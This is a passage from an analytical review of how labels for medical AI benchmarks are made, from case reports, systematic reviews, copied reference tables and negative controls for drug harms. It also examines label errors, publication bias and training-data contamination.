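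Other published diagnoses have weaker support. MedCaseReasoning, a larger benchmark by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), includes a patient who developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body. The doctors ruled out a return of the disease, a side effect of a transplant drug, and substance use, and then diagnosed schizophrenia. One model answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis", which was wrong according to the label. No laboratory test can settle that disagreement, so the label's reliability depends on how complete the doctors' list of alternatives was.

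A diagnosis based on formal criteria falls between one based on a test and one based on a doctor's judgment. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026, *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*) took 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease, from a database whose contributors diagnose it using published criteria. Another doctor can check whether a patient meets those criteria, but a patient who meets them may still not have the disease.

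A treatment label needs a different sort of evidence, because it compares the patient's outcome with one that the doctors could not observe. If they gave treatment A, it was a better choice than treatment B only if the patient did better than the same patient would have done after B. Suppose the woman's bleeding stopped after the needle procedure. It might have stopped anyway, or another procedure might have stopped it sooner or with less risk.

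A single case can be good evidence that a treatment works. If patients with a condition almost never improve on their own, and one improves within hours of starting a new drug, worsens when it is stopped and improves again when it is restarted, chance is a poor explanation. But the case doesn't show that a different drug would have failed, which the evaluator assumes when marking an answer wrong for recommending that drug.

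OGCaReBench does not require that the patient recovered. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.2 not to base questions on outcomes, and their instructions to raters do not mention whether the patient improved. One question concerns a man with AIDS and a worsening viral infection of the brain. The label, which would be the same whether he recovered or died, is to readmit him, start the cancer drug pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan.

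### Which cases become labels

The skew in published cases affects these labels too. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* that their 392 published cases may over-represent uncommon, instructive and tidy ones. Doctors and journals also have more reason to publish an inventive treatment that worked than one that failed. The benchmark papers do not measure the strength of this form of publication bias, but an invented example shows how it could affect a label.

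Suppose 100 patients with the same rare complication receive a new procedure and 40 recover, while another 100 receive the conventional treatment and 60 recover. Doctors publish a quarter of the new procedure's successes, one in twenty of its failures, and nothing about the conventional treatment because it is routine. The literature will then contain ten successes and three failures, all from the new procedure. An evaluator who bases a label on one of these 13 reports, chosen at random, will probably pick a success, and will then mark an answer recommending the conventional treatment wrong even though that treatment works more often.

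OGCaReBench's method selects for novelty a second time. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a list of 17 kinds of unusual action, such as a new surgical technique or an off-label use of a drug, and told it to look for one in each report. Cases in which doctors successfully used the usual approach are therefore unlikely to be included.

The citation filter then removes most of the answers that other researchers have followed up. Lee and colleagues reason that a report with few citations describes something still rare, and that several citations from other kinds of article suggest the idea may already be in a guideline. But a report may also have few citations because nobody noticed it or readers thought the treatment was a bad idea. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some reports have low visibility and rely on the raters to catch this, but a rater who reads only the question and answer cannot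 tell whether anyone has repeated the treatment.

The filter also removes reports regardless of what later trials found. Two later trials of a treatment would probably both cite the original report, so the filter would remove it whether they found the treatment effective or useless. Most of the remaining treatments have had no such test. That suits a benchmark about decisions that guidelines don't cover, but it gives little reason to call the answers correct.

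### What a mismatch means

Lee and colleagues told the raters that the gold answer reflects what the case report presents, "whether it is the standard or not". They wanted it to be one of the most reasonable answers and ideally the only one. The grading, however, treats every gold answer as the only reasonable one, so a model that recommends a sensible conventional treatment gets the same mismatch as one that recommends something dangerous.

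The best defence of this rule is that the questions describe the obstacles to standard care, but this works only if those obstacles exclude every reasonable option except the label. A model that recommended one of the procedures ruled out for the woman with bleeding veins would have made a real mistake. However, Lee and colleagues accept that some questions may have more than one appropriate answer.

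The paper also gives examples of mismatches from tests in which the model was given the source report. Some are fair, such as one in which a model recommended a scan from inside a girl's coronary artery, although her doctors had already done that scan and needed a different one. Others are hard to count as clinical errors. For a man bleeding into his chest from a damaged artery, the label was to arrange emergency angiography, which is X-ray imaging of the blood vessels. The model recommended urgent angiography with embolization, which blocks the bleeding vessel, and this was graded a mismatch because embolization comes after the step in the label. For the man with the brain infection, a model's recommendation of pembrolizumab was graded a mismatch because it left out the readmission and the repeat scan.

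Acceptable answers that don't match the label may account for a good part of the errors that remain when scores are high. Even when given the source report, GPT-5.2 missed the label on 10.2% of questions, or about 65. Another OpenAI model classified the errors and attributed more than 40% of GPT-5.2's (at least 26) mainly to doing a different task from the one in the question, often by adding later steps. Physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grading decisions they reviewed, but they were checking only whether answers matched the label. To find out how many mismatches were acceptable, the evaluator would have to show those answers to physicians who had not seen the label.

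Under SDBench's more lenient rule, a diagnosis counts as correct if it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged, so a missing detail matters only when it affects care. OGCaReBench's 56% is best described as how often GPT-5.2 named the step that the reporting doctors took, not as the share of patients for whom its advice was sound.

### Benchmarks that ask for a diagnosis

Most other benchmarks made from case reports ask for the diagnosis. CUPCase, by Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025), draws on one journal's reports from 2012 to 2020. RareArena, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), covers more than 4,000 rare diseases. The number of cases that people checked varies widely between benchmarks.

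| Benchmark | Cases | Label | Cases people checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPCase | 3,562 | Diagnosis | 35 in each round | 1% |
| MedCaseReasoning | 14,489 | Diagnosis | 100 | 0.7% |
| RareArena | 49,760 | Diagnosis | 100 | 0.2% |
| SDBench | 304 | Diagnosis | 56, for grading only | 18% |
| OGCaReBench | 639 | Next step | 639 | 100% |

Lee and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that their benchmark is more trustworthy, but the percentages measure different things. For SDBench, physicians reviewed how a model judge had graded answers to 56 cases, and Nori and colleagues do not describe any check of the published diagnoses. Perets and colleagues do not say that physicians did their checks. The kind of label also matters. Rating all 639 treatment choices cannot show that any of them was the best, while a diagnosis with a positive biopsy may need no further opinion. A diagnosis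 benchmark still needs a check that the question is fair and that the label was copied correctly.

The small checks found such problems. Perets and colleagues used a language model to delete the diagnosis from each case, but 5 of 35 sampled texts still named it. After a second deletion, they found no failures in another sample of 35. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 5% of the texts, or about 180 cases, still revealed the diagnosis, a sample of 35 would contain no failures about one time in six.

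In MedCaseReasoning, four physicians found that 92% of the sampled diagnoses were both faithful to the report and reasonable to infer from the question. If the other 8% reflects the failure rate in the test set, about 70 of its 897 questions have an unusable label. The real number may be lower because Wu and colleagues chose the test questions by stricter standards. Language models can screen far more cases than physicians can. *RareLens* (2026) used one to check whether the evidence in each report supported the diagnosis, and 157,525 cases passed this and three other tests. Whether this screening improves the labels depends on how often the model is right.

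Even a correct diagnosis can be an unfair label if the case text given to the model ends too early. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes two tasks in RareArena. In the screening task, the text stops before any diagnostic test, such as genome sequencing. In the confirmation task, it continues until just before the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's first answer was right in 33.1% of screening cases and 64.2% of confirmation cases. The two sets of cases differ, so the gap is not purely an effect of the missing tests. But a doctor who had only the screening text might also reasonably name a more common disease, and that answer would be marked wrong.

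These benchmarks also provide little information about false alarms. As Nori and colleagues point out, none of the patients in SDBench is healthy or has a harmless condition. The benchmark would therefore not penalize a model for suspecting a serious disease in everyone.

### Reports the model may have read

Published case reports may be in a model's training data, as may the LiverTox website. GPT-4o, the best model on CUPCase, was released years after the reports in that dataset were published. It chose the right diagnosis from four options 87.9% of the time when given the whole case, and 76.8% of the time when given only the first fifth of the text. Perets and colleagues take this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis, but GPT-4o could also have scored this well by remembering the reports or because the wrong options were easy to eliminate.

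Another possible explanation is that the opening of a report hints at the diagnosis, because doctors already know it when they write. Hirosawa and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by counting the words that each diagnosis shared with the case description. Correct diagnoses had more overlap than incorrect ones in about 57% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Shared words are therefore a weak clue, but this test would not detect subtler hints.

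Cases can also leak from one benchmark to another. Wu and colleagues released 13,092 of their cases as training material. The cases come from PubMed Central, a public archive that also supplied RareArena and OGCaReBench, and the journal that contributed the most is also the source of CUPCase. A developer who trains a model on this material may unknowingly train it on questions from other benchmarks.

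Changing the patient's details is a partial remedy. Lee and colleagues did this to make each question resemble a new patient, and Wang and colleagues reworded their cases in everyday language partly to make them harder to recognize. Such changes should help when a model has memorized a passage and needs the same words to recall it, but they don't remove what the model learned from the passage. A model trained on the report about reaching rectal veins through the sciatic foramen still retains that information when the patient's age changes, and the report's title alone contains the answer.

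The altered questions are also still easy to trace to their source reports. For 56% of them, a standard search method that compares only words ranked the source report first out of 53,617. A language model trained on the report might make the same connection. GPT-5.2 did much better with the source report than without it, so it can't have recalled every answer, but it's unknown how much of its score without the report came from recall.

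Altering a case can also make its label wrong. A new illness or a different age may change which treatment is best, and *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* warns that a language model may change the clinical meaning of a case when it rewrites one. OGCaReBench sensibly had raters read the altered questions, but the case report no longer shows that a real patient with those details received the treatment. Diagnoses are more likely to remain correct after alteration, because a physician can check whether the new details still fit the disease.

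A more reliable remedy is to use cases that appeared after the model's training ended. OGCaReBench's cut-off of 2022 is too early for this, since the version of GPT-5.2 it tests dates from December 2025. The cut-off may also have failed to exclude some older cases. One published example, about a blocked leg artery, seems to date from around 2012, judging by its archive number. Nori and colleagues set aside their 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the tested models' training data ended. The models tended to do better on these than on the full set, so memory probably does not explain their high scores.

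Newly published case reports work as unseen test cases only until developers train the next model, whose training data can include them. Unpublished hospital records stay out of training data longer. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* includes a test on such records, each cut off before the first mention of the diagnosis. However, outsiders cannot check the labels in unpublished records.

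## Labels made by reviewing the literature or copying a reference list

A case report shows what happened to one patient. To label a general claim, such as whether two drugs are dangerous together, an evaluator can review all the published studies that bear on it or copy the answer from someone who already has. A review draws on more evidence than a case report, but its label depends on which studies researchers published, which of them the reviewer found, and what rule the reviewer used to turn them into an answer. A copied label depends on the same things, often without the evaluator seeing them.

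### How a review produces a label

A systematic review is a literature review whose authors write down their method in advance so that others can repeat it. It has five steps when used to label a claim.

1. Fix the claim. The reviewers state which patients, drugs, comparison and outcome they mean. "Are drugs A and B safe together?" becomes "In adults taking B, does adding A raise the risk of hospital admission for bleeding within 30 days?"
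2. Search. They run recorded search terms in named databases, up to a stated date.
3. Screen. Two people separately read the abstracts and then the full articles, and discard those that don't meet written criteria.
4. Judge each study. A study is direct evidence if its patients, drugs, comparison and outcome match the claim. It is good evidence if its design makes other explanations of the result unlikely.
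5. Apply a written rule. For example, the label is "yes" if at least two good, direct studies found a higher risk and none contradicts them, "no" if such studies exclude any increase large enough to matter, and "unresolved" otherwise.

Suppose the search finds 400 articles and three pass screening. Two found more bleeding and the third was too small to tell, so the label is "yes". The label would have been "unresolved" if the rule had required three positive studies, or if the reviewers had also accepted studies of drugs chemically similar to A and two of those had found no increase. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the models' answers can therefore influence which model wins. The search can also affect the label. Shi and colleagues used primaquine as a control they thought was harmless, but a second search found evidence against it.

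### How certain the answer is

Reviewers commonly rate the strength of their evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels.

| GRADE level | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
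| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate |

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so they can rate the evidence on a drug's benefits high and the evidence on its harms low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed study designs, conflicting results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or suspected publication bias. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

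Evidence about rare harms usually ends up near the bottom of the scale. Reviewers mark down most trials for imprecision because the trials include too few patients, and observational studies start with a low rating.

An evaluator who records only the yes or no, without the level of certainty, treats a conclusion from twenty consistent trials like one from two weak studies. When the evidence is very weak, the answer "possibly, but the evidence is poor" is accurate, yet it may be marked wrong while a confident yes is marked right. Dropping the level of certainty also removes a warning that the label may not last, because one new study can easily reverse a conclusion with very low certainty.

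### Requiring direct evidence for the exact claim

Strict rules about direct evidence can leave most claims without a label. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroClaimBench, a benchmark for AI agents that analyse brain scans and decide which findings to report. A typical claim is that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people. Each claim has a fixed dataset and analysis plan, and the label records whether published research supports the claim.

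Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, assessed a fixed set of articles for each claim. An article counted only if both judged it direct evidence for the exact claim, matching its population, comparison, type of scan, outcome and direction of effect. A third model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, arbitrated. Neuroimaging experts then reviewed and finalized every label.

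Excluding the controls that Wei and colleagues made faulty on purpose, 317 usable claims needed a label from the literature, and only 96 got one. No article passed the test for the other 221, so they stayed unresolved and unscored. Another 55 items were too ambiguous or impossible to run, which brings the number without sufficient evidence to 276. Some of the shortage may arise because GPT-5.5 proposed 250 of the 291 questions in the main set, and perhaps nobody had ever studied some of them.

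Of the 96 labels, 47 are strict, meaning that the arbitrator agreed with at least one assessor and the experts reached consensus. The other 49 are provisional. Of these, 37 rested on the two assessors without the arbitrator's support. In the remaining 12, the arbitrator agreed with an assessor, so presumably the experts did not reach consensus. This suggests that the expert review affected some labels, although Wei and colleagues do not report how many verdicts the experts changed.

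Wei and colleagues recomputed the labels from the assessors' recorded votes under looser rules to see how much the strict rule mattered. Accepting articles that only partly matched a claim added four labels, all "unsupported". Accepting a single assessor's verdict added 42. The results changed little. At its strictest setting, CONFIRM, their system for deciding which findings an agent may report, accepted 41% of supported claims under the original rule and 37% under the loosest. It accepted 11% of unsupported claims under the original rule and between 7.4% and 9.1% under the looser ones.

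This is a useful check, but all the rules reuse the same models' votes on the same articles, so none of them would correct a mistake that the models share. Two of the rival systems that the benchmark grades also run on GPT-5.5, so the labels are only partly independent for those two.

Some labels that passed the strict rule may also be wrong. CONFIRM's strictest setting rejected 30 of the 51 scientific claims that the literature supported, and about 26 of those 30 failed to replicate in a second dataset. One failure does not refute a finding, since the second group of patients may have been too small or too different. But if some of those findings are false, the benchmark penalized CONFIRM for correctly rejecting them.

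### Studies that researchers did not publish

Publication bias can lead the literature to support a false claim, and it affects large studies as well as case reports. Selective reporting is a related problem in which researchers publish a study but present only the outcomes or analyses that came out well.

Turner and colleagues measured the combined effect in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) by comparing the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals. They could do this because companies that want a drug approved in the United States must show the FDA their trial results, including unpublished ones.

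| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) were apparently positive, but the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. They still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all the trials, so labels based on the journals would have been correct about whether a drug works at all. They would have been too favourable about how well it works, or if they had required, say, three-quarters of trials to be positive.

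For questions about benefit, these biases push labels towards "it works". For questions about harm, trial reports that leave out side effects push labels towards "safe", while case reports push them towards "harmful". To correct either bias, reviewers need to look beyond journals to trial registries, regulators' files or patient records, which contain results whether or not anyone chose to publish them.

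The bias is also hard to notice from a model's score, because a model that learned about antidepressants from the same journal articles will make the same mistake as the label. If another model takes the FDA's files into account, the evaluator will mark its answer wrong.

### Review conclusions as ready-made labels

Conducting a new review for every question is expensive, so some benchmarks use the conclusions of existing ones. A common source is Cochrane, an international organization known for careful systematic reviews. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, collected the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews from 2010 to 2025. GPT-4o turned each abstract into a question and an answer of "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence", with a separate label for evidence quality.

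Wang and Chen checked 100 of these labels by hand. They found 86 fully consistent with the source and 6 partly correct because of ambiguous wording. If the remaining 8% error rate holds across the full set, about 680 labels misstate the review they came from. This estimate doesn't include errors in the reviews themselves.

GPT-5 matched 67.8% of the answers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched 60.3%. Always answering "yes" would have matched 60.6%, because that was the answer to 5,167 of the 8,530 questions in the paper's breakdown.

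GPT-5 did worst where the label was "not enough evidence", matching only 37% of 1,054 cases. Wang and Chen suggest that the model gives confident answers and overlooks uncertainty. This fits another of their tests, in which GPT-5 rarely noticed when trials and observational studies disagreed, but it fits the results on the main question less well. Only 30% of GPT-5's "not enough evidence" answers matched the label, which implies that it gave about 1,300 of them, more than the 1,054 cases with that label, but often for the wrong questions.

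Some of those mismatches may be due to the labels. When a review finds a small effect with low certainty, one reader may summarize it as "yes" and another as "not enough evidence", and GPT-4o had to choose one as the label. For example, it chose "yes" for whether drugs that prevent clots reduce deaths among people with narrowed leg arteries. The review estimated a 24% reduction, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 40%. GPT-4o-mini answered "no", which was wrong about the review's result, but the "yes" label doesn't show that a little more evidence might change that result.

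The same study contains a hint that answers are most open to dispute where evidence is weakest. Wang and Chen also tested GPT-4o-mini on American Heart Association recommendations, each of which comes with a grade for the evidence behind it. The model was right 94% of the time. Of its errors, 81 were on recommendations based on limited data and only 3 were on those based on the best trials, though heart guidelines also contain far more of the first kind.

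More answer categories help a label record how certain a review's conclusion is. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), models choose from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect". An evaluator can then distinguish a treatment that studies have shown to make no difference from one that nobody has tested properly. Even so, if a review's conclusion is rated as very low certainty, exact agreement with it is a poor test of whether a model is right. An evaluator could score such questions separately, or accept any answer that conveys the doubt.

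Reviews also go out of date. If a 2012 review found too little evidence and a large trial answered the question in 2018, a label from the review penalizes a model for using the trial's result. The evaluator can add the date of the review's last search to the question, which makes the grading fair but tests what doctors knew in 2012. The evaluator can also use only new reviews, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) does by taking its labels from Cochrane conclusions published from July 2026 onwards. This also makes it less likely that a model has memorized the answer, although the paper does not claim to have eliminated that risk. *EvidenceAgentBench* states that its score measures agreement with Cochrane on a small set of questions, not safety in clinical use.

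When Wang and Chen gave GPT-5 the source abstract for questions it had missed, it matched 79% of the labels, compared with 23% when they gave it three other relevant abstracts instead. Each label is therefore closely tied to one document, and a model that has read the surrounding research may still not reproduce it. The 21% of labels that GPT-5 missed even with the source abstract would be a sensible place to look for labelling mistakes.

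### A copied table of drug combinations

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on questions from the perspective of people who use drugs. The aim was harm reduction, or making drug use less dangerous for people who are not going to stop. Of the 2,160 questions, 1,638 are yes-or-no questions about safety, 372 ask for a quantity such as how long an effect lasts, and 150 ask about the risk of combining two substances.

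The labels come from four sources:

- DrugScience, an independent scientific body
- Talk to Frank, the British government's drug information service
- Drugs and Me, run by health professionals and researchers
- TripSit, a community harm reduction project

Wang and colleagues wanted sources with expert or institutional backing, recent updates, open access and a regular layout that software could process. Open access and a regular layout make a source convenient but are little evidence of its accuracy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safety and quantity questions from passages in the sources. For the combination questions, a script turned each pair in a table on TripSit's wiki into the question "Is it safe to mix [Substance A] and [Substance B]?" and copied the table's risk category and explanatory note as the correct answer.

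The benchmark's only reference for its 150 combination questions is TripSit's combination chart. Volunteers run TripSit, and its community maintains the resources. People who want to change its drug database submit a proposal with their sources, which TripSit's team reviews. TripSit tells contributors that the combination chart has not had a substantial update in a while. When it released an earlier version of the chart, it described it as an "at-a-glance" reference and "certainly not intended as a sole reference point".

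The copied labels also don't show how strong the evidence is. The note for cocaine and cannabis explains that stimulants increase anxiety, but cites no study and gives no level of certainty. An evaluator can't tell whether the label rests on a trial, hospital records, users' experience or a guess based on how the drugs work. The online version, TripSit's *Drug Combinations*, now has an "Unknown" category. HRIPBench offers models six categories, from "dangerous" to three kinds of "low risk", but not "unknown", so a model that correctly answers that nobody has studied a combination can't be marked correct.

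The question template also causes trouble by leaving out the dose and the setting. The table classes opioids with ketamine as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit. One model answered that the combination is low risk under careful medical supervision, which Wang and colleagues count as a severe underestimate. Anaesthetists do give the two together while staff watch the patient's breathing. The answer would be dangerous advice for someone alone at home, but it does not contradict the table. In a question about quantity, the label was "more than" a certain dose. A model named a dose a third higher, and Wang and colleagues criticize it for exceeding the label by that amount. Their concern about recommending larger doses is reasonable, but the answer satisfies the label as written.

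The best accuracy on the safety questions rose from 88.8% to 95.3% when models could consult passages from the four sources. As with the systems that had access to LiverTox, this measures how well models look up answers in the sources, not whether the sources are right.

Copying labels from a professional reference would give them a more authoritative source, but it would not settle which answer is right, because such references disagree. Pharmacists check prescriptions against drug-interaction compendia, which rate how serious each interaction is. In *Concordance of Severity Ratings Provided in Four Drug Interaction Compendia* (2004), Abarca and colleagues found 406 interactions that at least one of four compendia rated as major. All four gave that rating to only 9 of them, or 2.2%. In *Comparative assessment of four drug interaction compendia* (2007), Vitry compared a partly different set,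 including the British National Formulary and a French compendium. Between 14% and 44% of the interactions that one compendium rated as major did not appear in another.

The 2.2% figure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because it leaves out the many pairs that no compendium rates as serious. Both studies are also nearly twenty years old or older, and editors have revised the compendia since. But they show how much the choice of compendium can matter. An evaluator who copies from one may mark an answer wrong that another would support. It is safer to record the ratings from several compendia and treat the disputed pairs separately. Even compendia that agree may rely on the same few case reports, as DILIrank and LiverTox may.

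### An answer key checked against the literature

Evaluators can also review the literature to check labels that someone else has written. The best-known example concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 academic contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam. Contributors first tried each question on leading models and could generally submit it only if the models failed. Expert reviewers then read the submitted questions, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

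In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, used a literature-search agent and outside experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature.

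The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. The exam also accepted only questions that models failed, which probably increased the share of wrong labels. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give a wrong answer to 50 of them. If models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 mislabeled questions, because a model that answers correctly will not match a wrong label. This raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 21%.

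The organizers had audited the exam themselves before releasing it. They had students from leading universities solve two samples of 200 questions, revised the set after the first round, and estimated from the second that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. They also report that a later review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, with several experts checking the questions, put disagreement at about 18%. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed would have raised that figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's.

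They give three reasons why a quick outside check finds too many errors. The first, which is persuasive, is that in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. The second is that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are not in the literature. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and it means that some labels depend on one person's report. The third is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so a checker should not require the answer to be right in general. This is fair, but only 24% of the questions are multiple choice.

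Neither side's figure is neutral. FutureHouse builds literature-search tools, so it naturally checks answers against the literature. The organizers let the question writers, who had competed for prizes and co-authorship, help settle disputes about their own questions. An error rate between 15% and 30% seems likely for these subjects, which is high for an exam on which leading models at the time scored about 25%.

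Several corrected versions have followed. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its check, and the organizers announced a version with regular updates. The most thorough revision is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts first judged each question and answer, using several models' attempts as supporting evidence. When a question looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections and a third chose the final version. Zhai and colleagues kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

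Many of those revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. On items where the question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, while its accuracy on the whole text-only set rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions were reworded or given a new answer. That share is well above the organizers' 15.4%, but it is not an error rate, because some of the changes corrected only notation.

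Models now do better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. One explanation is that easy questions with wrong labels would have passed the filter as hard ones. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to find suspicious labels and suggest repairs, so some labels may have moved towards answers that models tend to give, right or wrong. Experts made the final decisions, and it is mildly reassuring that Alibaba's Qwen model gained no more than most of its rivals. A stronger test would be to give a sample of the repaired questions to experts who had seen neither the old answers nor the models' attempts.

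## Labels for "no harm" and "not enough evidence"

Reviews and reference lists mostly record harms that somebody has noticed. An evaluator also needs drugs that do not cause the harm, because otherwise a model that answered yes to every question would get a perfect score. "No harm" labels are harder to justify. One well-documented patient who fell ill on a drug, recovered after stopping it and fell ill again on restarting it can establish that the drug is able to injure the liver. No number of healthy patients can rule out such an injury, because the next patient might be the first to suffer it. A defensible "no harm" label can therefore mean only that the harm is rarer than some stated rate.

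### Zero injuries among *n* users

Suppose *n* people take a drug and none suffers the injury. If the true injury rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no injuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator rules out any rate that would have produced at least one injury more than 95% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the one at which (1 − *r*)ⁿ equals 0.05, and it is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications, provided *n* is above 30.

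| Users, with no injuries | Highest rate not ruled out | Injuries at that rate among a million users | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% |

Companies typically test a new drug on 1,000 to 3,000 people before approval, according to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009). Most of the drugs withdrawn for liver damage had caused death or a transplant in no more than 1 in 10,000 users. Finding no severe liver injury in trials this small therefore doesn't justify the label "does not cause severe liver injury".

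The FDA guidance describes a partial solution. When a drug raises both liver enzymes and bilirubin (a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood), about 10% of patients die or need a transplant. If none of 3,000 closely observed patients shows this combination, its rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, which suggests that the rate of death or transplant is at most 1 in 10,000. The trial then gives as much reassurance as one ten times its size, but only if the 10% figure holds for the new drug.

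The 3/*n* rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded every injury, but spontaneous reporting misses most of them. If doctors report 6% of reactions, the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, then no reports from 30,000 users is about as informative as no injuries among 1,800 closely observed users. The true rate could then be as high as 1 in 600, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that the rule gives for 30,000 users.

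For common illnesses, the evaluator needs a comparison group because some users would fall ill even without the drug. Suppose 300 of 30,000 users have a heart attack within a year, and so do 300 of 30,000 similar people who do not take the drug. The drug could still have caused about 40 extra heart attacks among the users, or roughly 1 per 750 people, with chance variation masking the difference. The same number of users therefore supports a much weaker "no harm" label for heart attacks than for a rare injury with no other common cause.

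### How compilers build negative controls

A negative control is a pair, such as a drug and a harm, that the compiler labels as having no causal link. Compilers can rarely copy these from a database, because most databases of side effects list only positive pairs. SIDER 2, which draws on package inserts and other public documents, lists 3.23% of the possible pairs of its 996 drugs and 3,209 reactions. As *Standard-based comprehensive detection of adverse drug reaction signals* points out, a missing entry does not necessarily mean no link exists.

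The usual method is to search for evidence of harm and record a negative if the search finds none. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a US research programme on detecting drug harms in health records, searched product labels and the medical literature in this way. Its reference set covers 189 drugs and four harms: acute liver injury, acute kidney injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper gut. Of the 756 possible pairs of drug and harm, 165 are labelled positive, 234 are labelled negative and 357 have no label, according to *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment*.

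EU-ADR, a European project with a similar aim, used more sources and labeled fewer pairs. *A reference standard for evaluation of methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coloma, Avillach and colleagues, 2013) describes how the project searched published articles, product labels and the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports. Two experts then checked each pair separately, and a third settled disagreements. The project considered only drugs with enough users for a link to be detectable in its health records, which cover about 60 million person-years. This requirement is especially useful for negatives because it excludes drugs that look harmless only because few people take them. The final set has 44 positive and 50 negative pairs, and Coloma and colleagues expect to revise it as knowledge changes.

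Another approach is to pair drugs and harms at random and then discard known links. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) started with 62 positive pairs taken from changes to US product labels in 2013. It shuffled the same drugs and harms into new pairs and kept as negatives 75 in which the harm did not appear on the drug's label. Each drug and each harm appears about equally often among the positives and the negatives, so a system cannot score well just by learning which drugs are generally dangerous.

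The positive pairs in this set also show how quickly a negative label can become outdated. Harpaz and colleagues chose harms that were first added to drug labels in 2013. Someone who had checked the same drug labels a year earlier would have found no mention of these harms, and could have used any of the 62 pairs as a negative control.

Random pairing has a different weakness when the compiler relies on an automatic search, which can find nothing even when a link exists. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) built each negative control in *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* from two drugs and a harm. They picked pairs of drugs that none of three interaction references listed, added a random harm, and searched PubMed, the main index of medical articles, for both drug names together with either the harm or the word "interaction". They kept the combination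 if the search returned nothing, though they accept that this is not definitive evidence against a link.

The rule also tends to discard the best negatives. If researchers gave two drugs together and showed that they did not interact, their article would probably contain both names and the word "interaction", so the search would find it and the rule would drop the combination. Nobody has written about most of the 4,544 combinations that remain. Many are probably harmless, since most random combinations are, but an evaluator should not treat them as tested.

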